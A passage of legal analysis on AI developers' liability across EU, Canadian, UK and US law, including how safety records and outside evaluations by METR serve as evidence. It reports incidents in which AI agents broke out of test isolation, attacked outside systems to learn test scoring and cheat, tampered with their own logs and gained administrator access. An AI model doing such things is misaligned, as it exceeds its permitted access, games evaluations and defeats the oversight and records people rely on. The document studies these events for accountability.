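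These rules do little to help an injured person see the evidence. Only the company under investigation has a right to see the Commission's file, and it may use what it finds only in that case or related AI Act cases. The Commission generally may not publish business secrets. The injured person would have to ask the company for its own copies, through discovery in the United States or under the Product Liability Directive in Europe.

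#### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional duties.

By October the office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Citing Euronews, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient. California made a similar complaint about the blog posts it received from OpenAI. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

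Bloomberg reported that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, the Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act did not apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts have questioned how far the Commission's powers extend in such cases.

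The Commission has two good replies. In its 2025 guidelines, it took the view that a provider's duties cover a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. It could also argue that a failure to contain one model is evidence of how well the company assesses the risks of models it already sells. The second argument is safer because it does not require the test itself to fall within the Act. The company's framework would be important evidence for this argument, particularly if the company had used the same containment measures to justify an earlier release.

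The incidents also tested the reporting rules. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that seems to fit the attack on Hugging Face better than anything in SB 53. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

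### Software as a product

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, replaces a law from 1985. Under it, a claimant must prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that the company was careless, so a record of thorough testing is not in itself a defence.

The directive expressly includes software in its definition of a product, which settles a question that American courts have left open. In the recitals, the explanatory passages at the start, legislators added that this covers AI systems and software used over the internet. Only free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

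A chatbot company might still argue that its product works properly and that the harm came from information, which the recitals exclude. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the inaccurate advice was not part of the physical paper. Defendants will probably compare chatbots to the newspaper, but the comparison is weak because software is now a product in its own right and a chatbot is designed to produce answers.

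A claim can cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data. A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude this liability, so OpenAI's clause that people use ChatGPT at their sole risk would not protect it from such a claim. But a court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

The directive's start date will exclude many early claims. A correction in May 2026 clarified that the directive covers products released on 9 December 2026 itself, which the original text had left ambiguous. The 1985 law still governs anything placed on the market earlier, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. A later update might bring an older model under the new rules if it changes the model so much that the law treats it as a new product, though lawyers will probably argue about which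 updates qualify.

### How a product's presentation affects whether it is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its foreseeable uses and the needs of the people it is meant for. A company's publications can therefore help a court decide whether its product was defective. If the company advertises a chatbot as suitable for 13-year-olds, the court should ask what safety 13-year-olds need.

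Lowering expectations is much harder. The test depends on what the public at large is entitled to expect, and most of the public has never read a system card, so disclosing a 3% failure rate in one may do little to help a company. Under the recitals, a company also cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Courts treat a feature meant to prevent harm, such as an alert to parents, especially strictly, because they must consider whether it failed at its purpose.

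A company's warning can help prove that its product is defective. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a manufacturer had told doctors that a component in some of its pacemakers might gradually fail. The Court of Justice held that all the pacemakers in the group could count as defective, without proof that a particular patient's device had the fault. All users of a chatbot share the same model, so a claimant could use a published account of a dangerous fault in a similar way. However, the ruling relied on how vulnerable pacemaker patients are, and it would not make every error rate in a system card count as a defect.

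European law is also more open than American law to evidence of what a company did after an injury. The directive requires courts to consider a recall or other safety intervention, which Rule 407 would often exclude in the United States if the company acted voluntarily. It gives companies narrower protection, providing that a product is not defective solely because a better version came out later. Most continental courts have no equivalent of the hearsay rule, so a company can submit its own system card as proof of its testing, and the judge decides how much weight to give it.

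### When a company refuses to hand over its test data

Suppose a company releases a chatbot in January 2027 with a system card that reports safe answers to 97% of questions about medicines. In June a man in Austria asks it in German how much of a painkiller he can take. He takes the dose it recommends, which is twice the safe amount, and damages his kidneys. He sues the company and asks for the evaluation data behind the 97% figure.

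Litigants in many European countries have far weaker rights to an opponent's documents than Americans have in discovery. The directive improves their position, but the man must first present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. He should be able to do that with the conversation, his hospital records and an expert's report. The expert put the same question to the chatbot 50 times and got the dangerous dose six times.

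The court may then order disclosure, but only of what is necessary and proportionate. It would probably not order the company to hand over the chatbot's weights or all its safety tests. An order for the questions about medicines, the chatbot's answers and the grades would be much easier to justify. The company replies that its test will be useless if the questions leak, because future models could learn the answers. This concern is legitimate, but the court can address it by restricting who sees the data.

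The man has good reason to ask, because the published failure rate could be accurate and still be almost useless for judging the product he used. Suppose the company tested the chatbot on 2,000 questions, 1,900 in English and 100 in German, and it failed on 60, which gives the 3% rate in the system card. If 20 of those failures were in German, the failure rate would be 20% for German speakers and about 2% for English speakers.

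If the company still refuses after the court orders disclosure, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. The company can try to rebut the presumption, but that would be difficult without the data it is withholding. Refusing the request in his first letter would not have the same effect, because the presumption applies only when the company fails to disclose what the directive requires.

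Withholding the data does not directly create a presumption that the defect caused the injury. The man needs a second rule, under which a court presumes causation once a defect is established and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it. Kidney damage is consistent with advice to take too much of a painkiller. The company could argue that a defect the court has only presumed is not "established", or it could try to show that the man was already ill.

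If the company complies, the man may receive thousands of transcripts that he cannot interpret. The court can order the company to present them in an understandable form. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, causation or both, provided he shows that what he wants presumed is likely. Legislators gave the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

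He may not need the data, because a court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. This rule resembles the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan proposed for American courts, except that it leads to a presumption of defect instead of an inference of carelessness. The company would dispute that one wrong answer is an obvious malfunction in a product known to make mistakes.

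A further presumption applies if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. The AI Act's duties on systemic risk would not help this man, because they concern large-scale harm. Someone injured when a model attacked a hospital's computers would have a better argument. In either case, breaking a promise in the Code would not trigger the presumption, because the Code is voluntary.

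The rules have one significant gap, which is that a company must disclose only evidence at its disposal. A company that never tested questions in German therefore has no results to disclose. The man could still use the lack of tests to argue that the 97% figure misled German-speaking users.

### Could anyone have discovered the defect?

A company can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. Lawyers often call this the development risk defence. Published safety research will make it hard for AI developers to use, even though they often do not understand why their models behave as they do.

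The test is objective, so a company's own ignorance is no excuse. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the Court of Justice held that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced available, whatever the usual practice in the industry, but that it must have been accessible at the time. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, gave the example of research that a scholar in Manchuria publishes only in a local Chinese-language journal, which a European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to find.

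A rival's system card on a public website is far more accessible than that journal. If another developer had reported that chatbots give worse medical advice in German and explained how it tested for this, the Austrian man could use the report to defeat the defence. The company's own publications would be even better evidence. A result that a rival kept secret would probably not count, because outsiders had no access to it.

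The company's strongest reply would be that the research was too general. Papers have warned for years that language models can produce false statements, but such a warning does not necessarily show that anyone could have found a particular fault in a particular model. The man would want an expert to apply the published method to the chatbot and show that it reveals the problem. However, the company has the burden of proving that no accessible method would have revealed it.

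Older cases suggest that knowledge of a general danger may be enough to defeat the defence. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a mineral water bottle that had exploded because of a tiny crack. The producer could not detect every crack, but the industry knew that reused bottles sometimes had them, so the defence failed. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English court applying the 1985 directive reached the same result for blood infected with hepatitis C, because doctors knew of the risk even though at first no test could identify the infected bags.

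By that reasoning, a developer that knows its chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice cannot defend itself by saying it could not predict which conversations would go wrong. Showing that nobody knows how to fix the fault would not help either, because the defence concerns whether a defect was discoverable. Every major developer knows about jailbreaks, for example, and none can prevent them all. The claimant would still have to show that a chatbot vulnerable to jailbreaks is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

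The date of the research matters too. Under the 1985 law, courts looked at what was known when the product went on the market. The new directive also refers to the period when the product was within the manufacturer's control, which includes the ability to supply updates. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps control of it after release. So if a rival published the German-language test in March 2027, the man could argue that the company should have run it before his injury in June, even though the chatbot came out in January. The company might answer that the directive lists the two periods as alternatives and that it needs to satisfy only one, but that reading would give the reference to control almost no effect for software.

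The defence is most likely to succeed when nobody had described the kind of failure and no existing test could reveal it. Even then, its availability may depend on the country. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow it under the 1985 law, and the new directive lets countries keep such exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Countries can also introduce new exclusions for specific types of product if the public interest justifies them.

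### National laws and the withdrawn AI liability proposal

Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law by the same date. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025, and the cabinet approved a bill that December. Apart from the options on development risks, countries have little freedom to make the rules stricter or more lenient.

Claimants could be worse off if a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, because EU law generally does not let people enforce a directive directly against a private company. The country's courts must then interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they may not be able to create a new presumption that way. In that case, the injured person might have a claim for compensation against the state.

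In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so that October.

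The withdrawal matters most to those the Product Liability Directive leaves out. Only natural persons can claim under that directive, and it does not cover purely financial losses. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to sue under national fault law. It could not rely on the new presumptions, and its access to the developer's test records would depend on what the national courts allow.

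## When does a record of safety work excuse or reduce liability?

A record of safety work fully excuses a company only under laws that make reasonable care a defence, and legislators wrote most of those laws without AI in mind. In the United States, a good record is more likely to reduce a penalty than to prevent one. In either case, the company must show that its staff followed its safety policies, because courts and prosecutors give little credit for written policies alone.

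### Proving all reasonable care in Canada

Canada's due diligence defence comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978). The city had hired a contractor to dispose of its rubbish, and the contractor's dump polluted nearby water. Prosecutors charged the city under Ontario's water law, and the lower courts disagreed about whether fault mattered.

To convict someone of a true crime in Canada, a prosecutor has to prove intention, knowledge or recklessness. For an absolute liability offence, taking care is no defence. Justice Dickson, writing for a unanimous court, placed most regulatory offences between the two. For these, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the prohibited event happened, but the accused can escape conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it took all reasonable care. Canadian lawyers call these "strict liability"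 offences, although in American product law the phrase usually means that care is no defence.

Dickson thought absolute liability punished careful people without any benefit. In a passage quoted by LawNow, he saw "no evidence that a higher standard of care results from absolute liability". Someone who already takes every reasonable precaution has little reason to take more if no amount of care can excuse them.

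The court ordered a new trial instead of acquitting the city, because the city had offered no evidence of due diligence, as Riverview Legal's *Strict Liability, Absolute Liability, Mens Rea* explains.

Dickson also said that an employer must prove it had a proper system for preventing the offence and took "reasonable steps to ensure the effective operation of the system". An AI developer's safety framework could help prove the first. To prove the second, the company would need test logs, monitoring alerts and evidence of what managers did about them.

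Courts compare the accused with a reasonable person in similar circumstances, according to the Criminal Law Notebook. In 1992 an Ontario judge listed factors that Canadian courts still use, including how serious and foreseeable the harm was, what alternatives existed, what the industry did, what precautions cost and how quickly the accused responded to the problem.

Another Ontario case from 1992 concerned containers of chemical waste that an official had found decaying outdoors at a Bata shoe factory. The judge convicted the company, its president and the factory's general manager but acquitted the chairman, Thomas Bata, although all three executives worked under the same environmental policy. The chairman had issued environmental instructions, relied on an experienced manager and dealt promptly with problems that reached him. The president had known about the containers for months without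 making sure that anyone removed them, and the general manager had delayed while looking for a cheaper contractor.

By that reasoning, an AI company's chief executive could rely on a competent safety team until she received a warning, but a head of testing who had seen the failed test could not defend himself by pointing to the company's framework.

### Britain's procedures defences

British law has long had similar defences for consumer offences. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price. Its manager had failed to notice that the reduced-price packets had run out. The House of Lords acquitted Tesco because it had set up a proper system for supervising its stores and the manager had failed to follow it.

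The Tesco result helped large companies because they could blame junior staff, who make most of the mistakes. An AI developer could not blame its model in quite the same way. The statute allowed Tesco to blame "another person", and a model is not a legal person, so a court would probably treat the model's behaviour as part of the system the company had to control.

Under section 7 of the UK Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone who performs services for it, such as an employee or agent, pays a bribe to win it business. The company's only defence is to prove that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. Government guidance recommends procedures proportionate to the risk, commitment from senior managers, risk assessment, checks on business partners, training, and regular review.

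Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment company with about 30 employees, tried this defence in 2018. Its managing director had paid about £10,000 to a client's project manager to help win contracts worth £6 million. A new chief executive discovered the payments, stopped a further one and reported the matter to the police. The company argued that a small business did not need elaborate procedures, and pointed to its policies on honest dealing, its invoice approval process and the anti-bribery clauses in its contracts.

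The jury convicted the company anyway. Juries do not give reasons, but the company had no specific bribery policy at the time and little evidence that it had trained anyone. It adopted a proper policy only after discovering the payments. An AI developer that writes its testing procedure after an incident would have the same problem, however good the new procedure is.

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created a similar offence of failing to prevent fraud, which took effect on 1 September 2025. It applies to large organisations when an employee, agent or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. The organisation has a defence if it proves that its prevention procedures were reasonable in all the circumstances, or that it was reasonable to have none. The government warns in its guidance that a company will rarely be able to justify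 having done no risk assessment.

### Which of these laws could reach harm caused by AI?

Few due diligence laws apply to the harms that AI developers worry about most. Many cover a particular result, such as pollution, whatever technology caused it. Others cover dishonesty by people, so they could apply to lies about an AI system but not to what the system does by itself.

| Law | Could it reach harm caused by an AI system? |
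|---|---|
| Canadian strict liability offences, such as pollution | Yes, if the system causes the prohibited result. If AI software running a factory releases waste, the factory's operator is a more likely defendant than the developer. |
| Canada's Competition Act | It reaches misleading safety claims, not the harm itself. Due diligence can protect a company from civil penalties. |
| UK Bribery Act | Almost never. A person has to pay the bribe. |
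| UK offence of failing to prevent fraud | Yes, if an employee uses AI to defraud someone or lies to a customer about safety tests. Probably not if an AI agent deceives someone without any human being dishonest. |
| UK Health and Safety at Work Act | Possibly, if a company's operations expose people to physical danger. The company must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | It reaches companies that give regulators false safety information about self-driving vehicles or withhold it. They can plead due diligence. |

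The Health and Safety at Work Act covers risks to the public as well as to employees, and a prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone was hurt. But its application to a chatbot is untested, and a developer would argue that Parliament was thinking of factories and building sites.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was broader and would have created AI offences with a due diligence defence, but it died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Neither country's existing defences would protect a developer from an ordinary negligence claim, although the same evidence would help it argue that it had taken reasonable care.

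### Lower penalties in the United States

American federal law has no general due diligence defence to corporate crime, though securities law gives directors and underwriters such a defence against some civil claims. A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job, at least partly to benefit the company, even if the employee broke company rules. A compliance programme, a company's system for preventing and detecting lawbreaking, mainly affects whether prosecutors bring charges and how large the fine is.

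Suppose an AI company's salesman lies to a federal agency about safety tests to win a contract, and the company is convicted of fraud. Under the US Sentencing Guidelines, the judge starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three figures: an amount from the Guidelines' table, the company's gain, and the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Assume the base fine is $20 million.

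The judge then works out a culpability score, which starts at five points. An effective compliance programme reduces the score by three. Cooperating with investigators and accepting responsibility reduces it by two, or by five if the company also reported the crime promptly and before the government was about to find out. The score sets the range of the fine. Five points means 1 to 2 times the base, two points means 0.4 to 0.8 times, and zero or less means 0.05 to 0.2 times.

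| What the company did afterwards | Fine without an effective programme | Fine with one |
|---|---|---|
| Did not cooperate | $20–40 million | $8–16 million |
| Cooperated and accepted responsibility | $12–24 million | $1–4 million |
| Also reported the crime promptly | $1–4 million | $1–4 million |

In this example, the programme can save the company many millions, but prompt reporting saves as much or more. A company also loses credit for its programme if, after learning of the crime, it unreasonably delays reporting it.

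If the company had at least 5,000 employees and a top executive took part in the fraud, the score would rise to ten and the range to $40–80 million. The company would normally also lose the programme credit, however good its written policies were.

Judges rarely give this credit. The Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had received it. Programmes may still help, since companies with good ones may commit fewer crimes or persuade prosecutors not to charge them. But the figure suggests that a company in court should not count on the reduction.

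A record of care can also reduce what a company pays in a civil case. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that an employer's good-faith efforts to obey discrimination law can protect it from punitive damages for a manager's discriminatory decision. California judges setting penalties under the Unfair Competition Law must consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was. If California proves its case over the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could use evidence of genuine safety work to argue for a smaller penalty.

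### The Justice Department's three questions

The Justice Department tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's compliance programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority to function, and works in practice. The September 2024 version of this guidance also covers how companies manage the risks of the AI they use.

Preventing crime is different from preventing dangerous model behaviour, and prosecutors have not said they will treat programmes for the two alike. The questions are still useful for examining an AI safety record, because answering them requires looking beyond the published policy.

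#### Is it well designed?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed safety publications from any AI developer. In the misalignment section, the company defends a series of separate claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This structure helps courts and regulators because they can examine each claim separately.

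In October, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment in high-stakes settings (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers broadly agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

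That criticism matters for a company that has to prove its care, because passing a weak test is little evidence that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and a test would expose a dangerous model only 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls only to about 8%. If the test would expose 90% of dangerous models, a pass would reduce the chance to about 1%. A company could truthfully publish that its model had passed in either case, but it would have learned much more from the second test.

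METR's reviewers had Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company may have good security reasons to leave out such examples, but if it later relies on the public version to prove it took care, its opponent can use discovery to ask for the internal one.

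METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered the risk that AI will greatly speed up AI research. METR had much more access this time. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but it thought Anthropic had understated how much progress was accelerating. METR also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

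In a companion assessment, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the company thought this evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central question. A judge could review the redacted evidence under a confidentiality order, so the redactions would matter less in court than they do to the public.

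Anthropic could not simply show a jury METR's conclusion that the risk was low, because the review is hearsay when offered to prove that point. The company would probably need a witness from METR or its own expert. A METR witness would have to answer questions about the weaknesses the reviewers found.

#### Does it have enough resources and authority?

Prosecutors ask whether the people who run a programme have enough staff, access to data and independence from commercial managers. They also look for evidence that employees can raise problems without fear. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is relevant to both points, but the facts are in dispute.

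The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI alleged that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). A week later the researchers published a letter denying this. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), they addressed it to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

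Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both sides. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not publicly explain what information the researchers had mishandled.

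If the researchers are right, the dispute would be evidence that OpenAI's safety staff lacked the independence its publications imply. If OpenAI is right, it enforced a reasonable rule, because a company that handles dangerous technology needs strict control of its information. A court would want to see the policy, the materials and how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rule.

Insiders like these could be important witnesses in a case about any safety publication they worked on, because they can say whether staff ran a test as the company described it and whether managers ignored the result. Their reported complaint is about OpenAI's priorities, not falsified tests, so their evidence may not contradict a particular system card. They would probably have to testify in person, because the hearsay rule for employees' statements covers only what they said while employed. OpenAI's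 lawyers would then suggest that they were bitter about losing their jobs.

#### Does it work in practice?

A programme can fail once and still be effective. The Sentencing Guidelines expressly allow for this, and Canadian law requires reasonable care, not perfection. Prosecutors therefore look at how a company found the problem, how quickly it reacted and whether it looked for other problems.

OpenAI was slow to detect the Hugging Face attack, and did not know about the breach until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). It did better at cooperating with outside investigators, reaching an agreement with METR on 29 July and providing more data when the investigators pointed out gaps.

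The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is unusually detailed. Over six days at OpenAI, the investigators studied about 1,300 transcripts of AI agents' actions and reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI's test would be scored so that they could cheat on it.

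The report is strong evidence of what the agents did, but it is not evidence that OpenAI took reasonable care. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and agreed to seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. In response to California's lawsuit, OpenAI's spokesman mentioned the independent reports the company had published since July, but this one contains no opinion on whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

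The records of the attack had weaknesses. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion, and later provided a broader set of 1,196. Wijk and colleagues estimated that the final collection captured just over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board between 7 and 13 July.

The agents had also tried to tamper with their own logs. In about 7% of the transcripts they successfully disguised some of their commands, although the investigators found only small and obvious examples. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the computers that stored it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

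Courts usually trust automatic logs more than people's later recollections because a machine has no motive to lie. Here the systems under investigation had a reason to change the logs and some ability to do so, which is a new problem for the law of evidence. A developer that expects to rely on its logs should keep copies where its models cannot access them.

The investigators also had too much material to read in full, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found mistakes in its analysis and acknowledged that they might not have noticed if it had lied. An opposing lawyer would raise this at trial, and a careful expert would have people check the most important passages.

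An outside check can improve a company's record of its own incidents. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while collecting material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

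The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A prosecutor could criticise it for taking seven months to find the January incident. But it corrected its public account, notified the organisations affected and widened the search, much as the guidance on compliance programmes recommends.

### How independent is the outside check?

METR is the best-known outside evaluator of AI developers, and critics question its independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with employees of those companies. Gyges argues that the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from this work.

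The terms of METR's reviews have varied. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes to wording, clarity and methodology in response to Anthropic's comments, but did not change its conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the missing material mattered. OpenAI had similar redaction rights over the August investigation. METR took no payment for that investigation but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

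Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. They wrote that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. A court would probably treat such a report as useful but imperfect. It deserves more weight than a company's assessment of itself and less than an investigation by someone with a legal right to see everything.

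METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which is some evidence that it does not simply approve what its hosts write and makes its favourable conclusions more credible. It also keeps track of what it has reviewed. In March, for example, METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of an earlier Anthropic report and explained how they differed, so a lawyer can tell which text METR had assessed.

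Independent evaluation would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Unlike financial auditors, who can compare a company's accounts with established rules, AI evaluators often have to decide what the rules should be.

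### What makes a record persuasive?

Evidence from older industries suggests that good documentation can reduce liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that thorough governance records could help a company in court and make insurance easier to get. This is evidence of professional opinion rather than of case outcomes. Extensive paperwork also does not guarantee care. The paper describes how formal compliance procedures in Japan's nuclear industry allowed officials to overlook known dangers before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

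The quality of the record matters more. Suppose a user is hurt in June after a very long conversation with a chatbot released in February, and the developer has to prove that it took reasonable care. The first of its two records is a statement from July: "We test extensively for safety in extended conversations." The second is an engineer's log from January:

> On 14 January, we ran 400 conversations of 200 messages each, found nine unsafe replies, and put the release on hold. On 19 January, we repeated the test after a fix and found two unsafe replies. We reviewed the results with the head of safety, who approved the release with extra monitoring.

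The log is far better evidence. The engineer wrote it before anyone was hurt, so she had no lawsuit to prepare for, and an expert can check whether 400 conversations were enough. It also shows that a bad result delayed the release, which is the best proof that managers took the tests seriously. If an outside evaluator had repeated the test and found a similar failure rate, the company would not have to rely on its engineer's honesty.

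The developer still has to connect the log to the product that hurt the user. Och recommends version control and audit trails because a model may change several times between a test and an injury. Aviation regulators expect similar traceability for aircraft software. In this case, the developer should be able to show that the model it tested on 19 January was the one it released in February, and that any later update went through the same test.

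Other internal documents can discredit even a good log. If the head of safety had written to a colleague on 19 January that "nobody has time to look at the monitoring", the jury would doubt that the extra monitoring happened. The company's lawyers need to find that message before they present the log as proof of care.

A company's public statements can also conflict with each other. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' intrusions were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Such a correction helps show good faith, but an opponent would still use the original letter to question the company's first account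 of any other incident.

The two unsafe replies that remained in January are the most difficult part of the log for the developer because they prove it knew the problem was not completely fixed. Reasonable care does not require a perfect result, but the company will have to explain why it considered two failures in 400 acceptable. If the head of safety recorded her reasons at the time, such as that the replies were mild and monitoring would quickly catch worse ones, the jury can judge the decision by what she knew in January. Otherwise, she will have to reconstruct her reasons in testimony after the injury.

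## What changes when investors rely on safety statements?

An investor who loses money on a company's shares can sue over a misleading safety statement even if the company's product never hurt anyone. If the statement was in the document the company filed to sell those shares, the investor does not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. Anthropic became subject to this liability in November 2026, when it first sold shares to the public.

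### Fraud and false registration statements

The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued Rule 10b-5, the general rule against securities fraud, under a 1934 statute. An investor suing under it must prove that the company made a false or misleading statement of material fact, that it did so intentionally or recklessly, that she relied on the statement, and that the misstatement caused her loss. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. When an event may never happen, courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be, so even a small chance of a disaster may be material.

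Intent is usually the hardest part of an investor's case to prove. Under a 1995 statute, the investor must set out facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness before she gets any discovery. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that the inference of intent or recklessness must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. A system card could help her meet that standard. If a company published a bad test result in its system card in March and told investors in April that the model had passed, the card would be evidence that the company knew its April statement was false.

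Reliance is much easier for investors to prove than for people injured by a chatbot. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let courts presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects public information. An investor who relied on that price can therefore sue over a system card she never read.

A safety document can support a fraud claim even if the company did not write it for investors. In *In re Carter-Wallace* (1998), the Second Circuit held that detailed drug advertisements in medical journals could support such a claim because analysts might use them to value the manufacturer. Analysts have at least as much reason to read a system card as a drug advertisement. But the investors lost two years later because they had not shown that the company was reckless.

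Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers only the registration statement, which a company must file with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. An investor can sue if any part of the statement was false or misleading on a material point when it took effect, or if the company left out something that the rules required. She usually does not have to prove that she relied on the statement, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake.

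Suppose a developer writes in its registration statement that its filters block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, and engineers later find that a faulty test inflated the figure. The good-faith exception in SB 53 might protect the developer from a state penalty, but Section 11 has no such exception for the company.

In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that investors suing under Section 11 must trace their shares to the registration statement they are challenging, which gets difficult once insiders start selling shares it doesn't cover. Section 11 also limits damages based on the offer price. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and they opened at $111.50. If the price later fell to $60, an investor who bought at the opening price would have lost $51.50 a share but could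 claim at most $23 under Section 11. She could seek more under Rule 10b-5, but she would have to prove how much of the fall the misstatement caused.

### Who can plead due diligence?

Directors, the executives who sign the registration statement and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can also be held liable under Section 11. Unlike the company, they can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document was accurate.

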